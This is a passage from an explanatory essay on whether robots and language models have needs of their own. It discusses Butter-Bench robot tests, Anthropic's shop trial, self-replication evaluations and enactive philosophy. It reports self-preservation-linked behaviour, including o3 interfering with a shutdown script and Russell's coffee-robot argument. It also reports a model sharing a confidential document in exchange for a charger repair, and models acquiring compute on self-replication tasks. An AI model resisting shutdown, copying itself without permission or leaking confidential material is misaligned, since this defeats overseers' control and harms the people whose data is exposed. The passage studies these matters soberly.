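Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the models, 40%, while the people averaged 95%. Using the best model for each task would have raised the average to only 50%. Each model had five runs per task, so one lucky run changes a score by 20 points. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on the route to the kitchen to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, through the walls, and after enough failed moves the robot sometimes drifted round the corner by accident.

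The results for noticing an absence are more convincing, because all six models failed all five times. A robot that relies on people for power needs to notice whether anyone is there to ask. However, these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

The models also had little information about the body they were controlling. They would try to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even after that, one model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. In 1962, the Hopkins automaton had avoided stairs using four sensors and no concept of stairs.

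### The failed docking

Returning to the charger should have been easy because the robot's base had its own docking software. The model only had to bring the robot close enough and give the command. Four of the six models completed the whole delivery, including docking, in two of their five attempts.

Early in the project, the charging dock broke while the robot's battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, was controlling the robot. Its first replies were sensible, reporting that the battery was at 19% and not charging, and recommending that someone check the dock's power supply and clear any obstacles. But it kept receiving the same instruction to redock, and after about twenty rounds it was producing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking.

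This apparent panic is very weak evidence that the model needed power. The model ran on servers elsewhere, so a flat battery in the robot would not have switched it off. Its training text contains plenty of comedy about malfunctioning robots, and a long series of identical failures may have made similar text a likely continuation. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

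They also turned the situation into a test by making two models believe the charger was broken and offering to repair it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without realising the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but told the person where to find the laptop. To find out whether the threat of losing power made a difference, one would have to make the same request to a model whose robot was fully charged.

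### Computing capacity

A language model runs on server processors that someone else houses, cools and supplies with electricity, so it has no battery to look after. The company that offers the model usually pays for this. A model could in principle pay for it by earning money and renting a server, much as an office worker earns money to buy food.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, which developed Butter-Bench, tested a small part of this by letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money over about a month, partly because the model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. A second trial with newer models went better. But even a profitable shop would have relied on its owners for premises and on friendly staff as customers.

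More worryingly, a model might obtain computing capacity without permission and copy itself onto it, which researchers call self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for some of the skills this would take. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 simplified tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

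The increase is large, but the UK AI Security Institute considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Real self-replication would require many steps in the right order, without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing capacity, and struggled to start a copy on that capacity and keep it running. The institute had found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

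The 11 tasks come from a set of 20, so the 60% score does not measure self-replication as a whole. It is still better evidence of breadth than a robot returning to its charger, because the tasks require several kinds of knowledge, including finance and computer administration. A model that succeeded would still depend on the people who run the data centre.

### Whether a machine needs a need

Some cognitive scientists think that none of these machines has goals. According to the enactive view, a living thing constantly rebuilds itself from the materials around it, and other things are good or bad for it because they help or endanger that process. A bacterium doesn't need to be assigned a goal for sugar to matter to it, because it would fall apart without sugar.

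In *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003), Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a body and sensors do not give a robot goals of this kind. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke developed the argument in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). They held that a system with such goals must produce and maintain itself, and must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive.

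A robot with a low battery fails these conditions. It can sit uncharged in a cupboard for a month and work again after an hour on the charger, which a starved animal cannot do. Its low-battery signal sends it to the charger only because an engineer connected the two. The engineer could reverse the connection so that the signal sent it away from chargers, and nothing in the robot would detect a mistake.

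EcoBot-III comes closer because it carries bacteria that digest food and generate its current. Only the bacteria would starve without food, though, and the current doesn't replace the robot's worn parts. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* notes that few studies have given artificial agents bodily needs other than energy, such as keeping their motors intact or their temperature within safe limits. It also describes a simulation by Lowe and colleagues in which robots depended on an artificial metabolism and, over many generations, evolved simple camera movements that anticipated what they would need to see. A need for energy can therefore shape abilities other than feeding, at least in a simulation whose designers specified the need.

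The usual reply is that a machine can be competent at pursuing goals it was assigned, as with a household robot that takes its goals from the householder. Employees also spend much of their day on goals that someone else set, and some of the goals people choose for themselves, such as winning a hunger strike, work against their survival. A defender of the enactive view could answer that only a living being would come to care about politics. That may be true, but it concerns where the striker's goal came from, not how well the striker pursues it.

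An assigned goal can also give a machine a reason to protect its power supply. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a robot that plans well enough will try to stay on, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes interfered with a script that would have shut down its computer before it finished a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's training may have rewarded finishing tasks more than obeying instructions, which would explain the behaviour without any drive to survive. A robot like Russell's would protect its battery only as far as fetching the coffee required, and might drain it completely to finish the delivery.

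The enactive view is stronger on situations that nobody foresaw. An animal that eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill learns to avoid the berry, though no one had defined eating it as a failure. A robot whose only goal is to make coffee gets no such signal when the work slowly wears out its wrist. Its makers could give it the broader goal of still making coffee in ten years, so that damage to the wrist would interfere with that goal. The robot would then have to discover that its wrist was wearing out and work out what to do, which depends on its world model and its ability to learn.

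Nobody has built a machine that clearly meets Froese and Ziemke's conditions, so nobody has directly tested whether such a machine would pursue goals in more domains than one with assigned goals. But having a need of its own is not enough to make a system broad, because bacteria meet both conditions and each kind can live only in the surroundings it evolved for.
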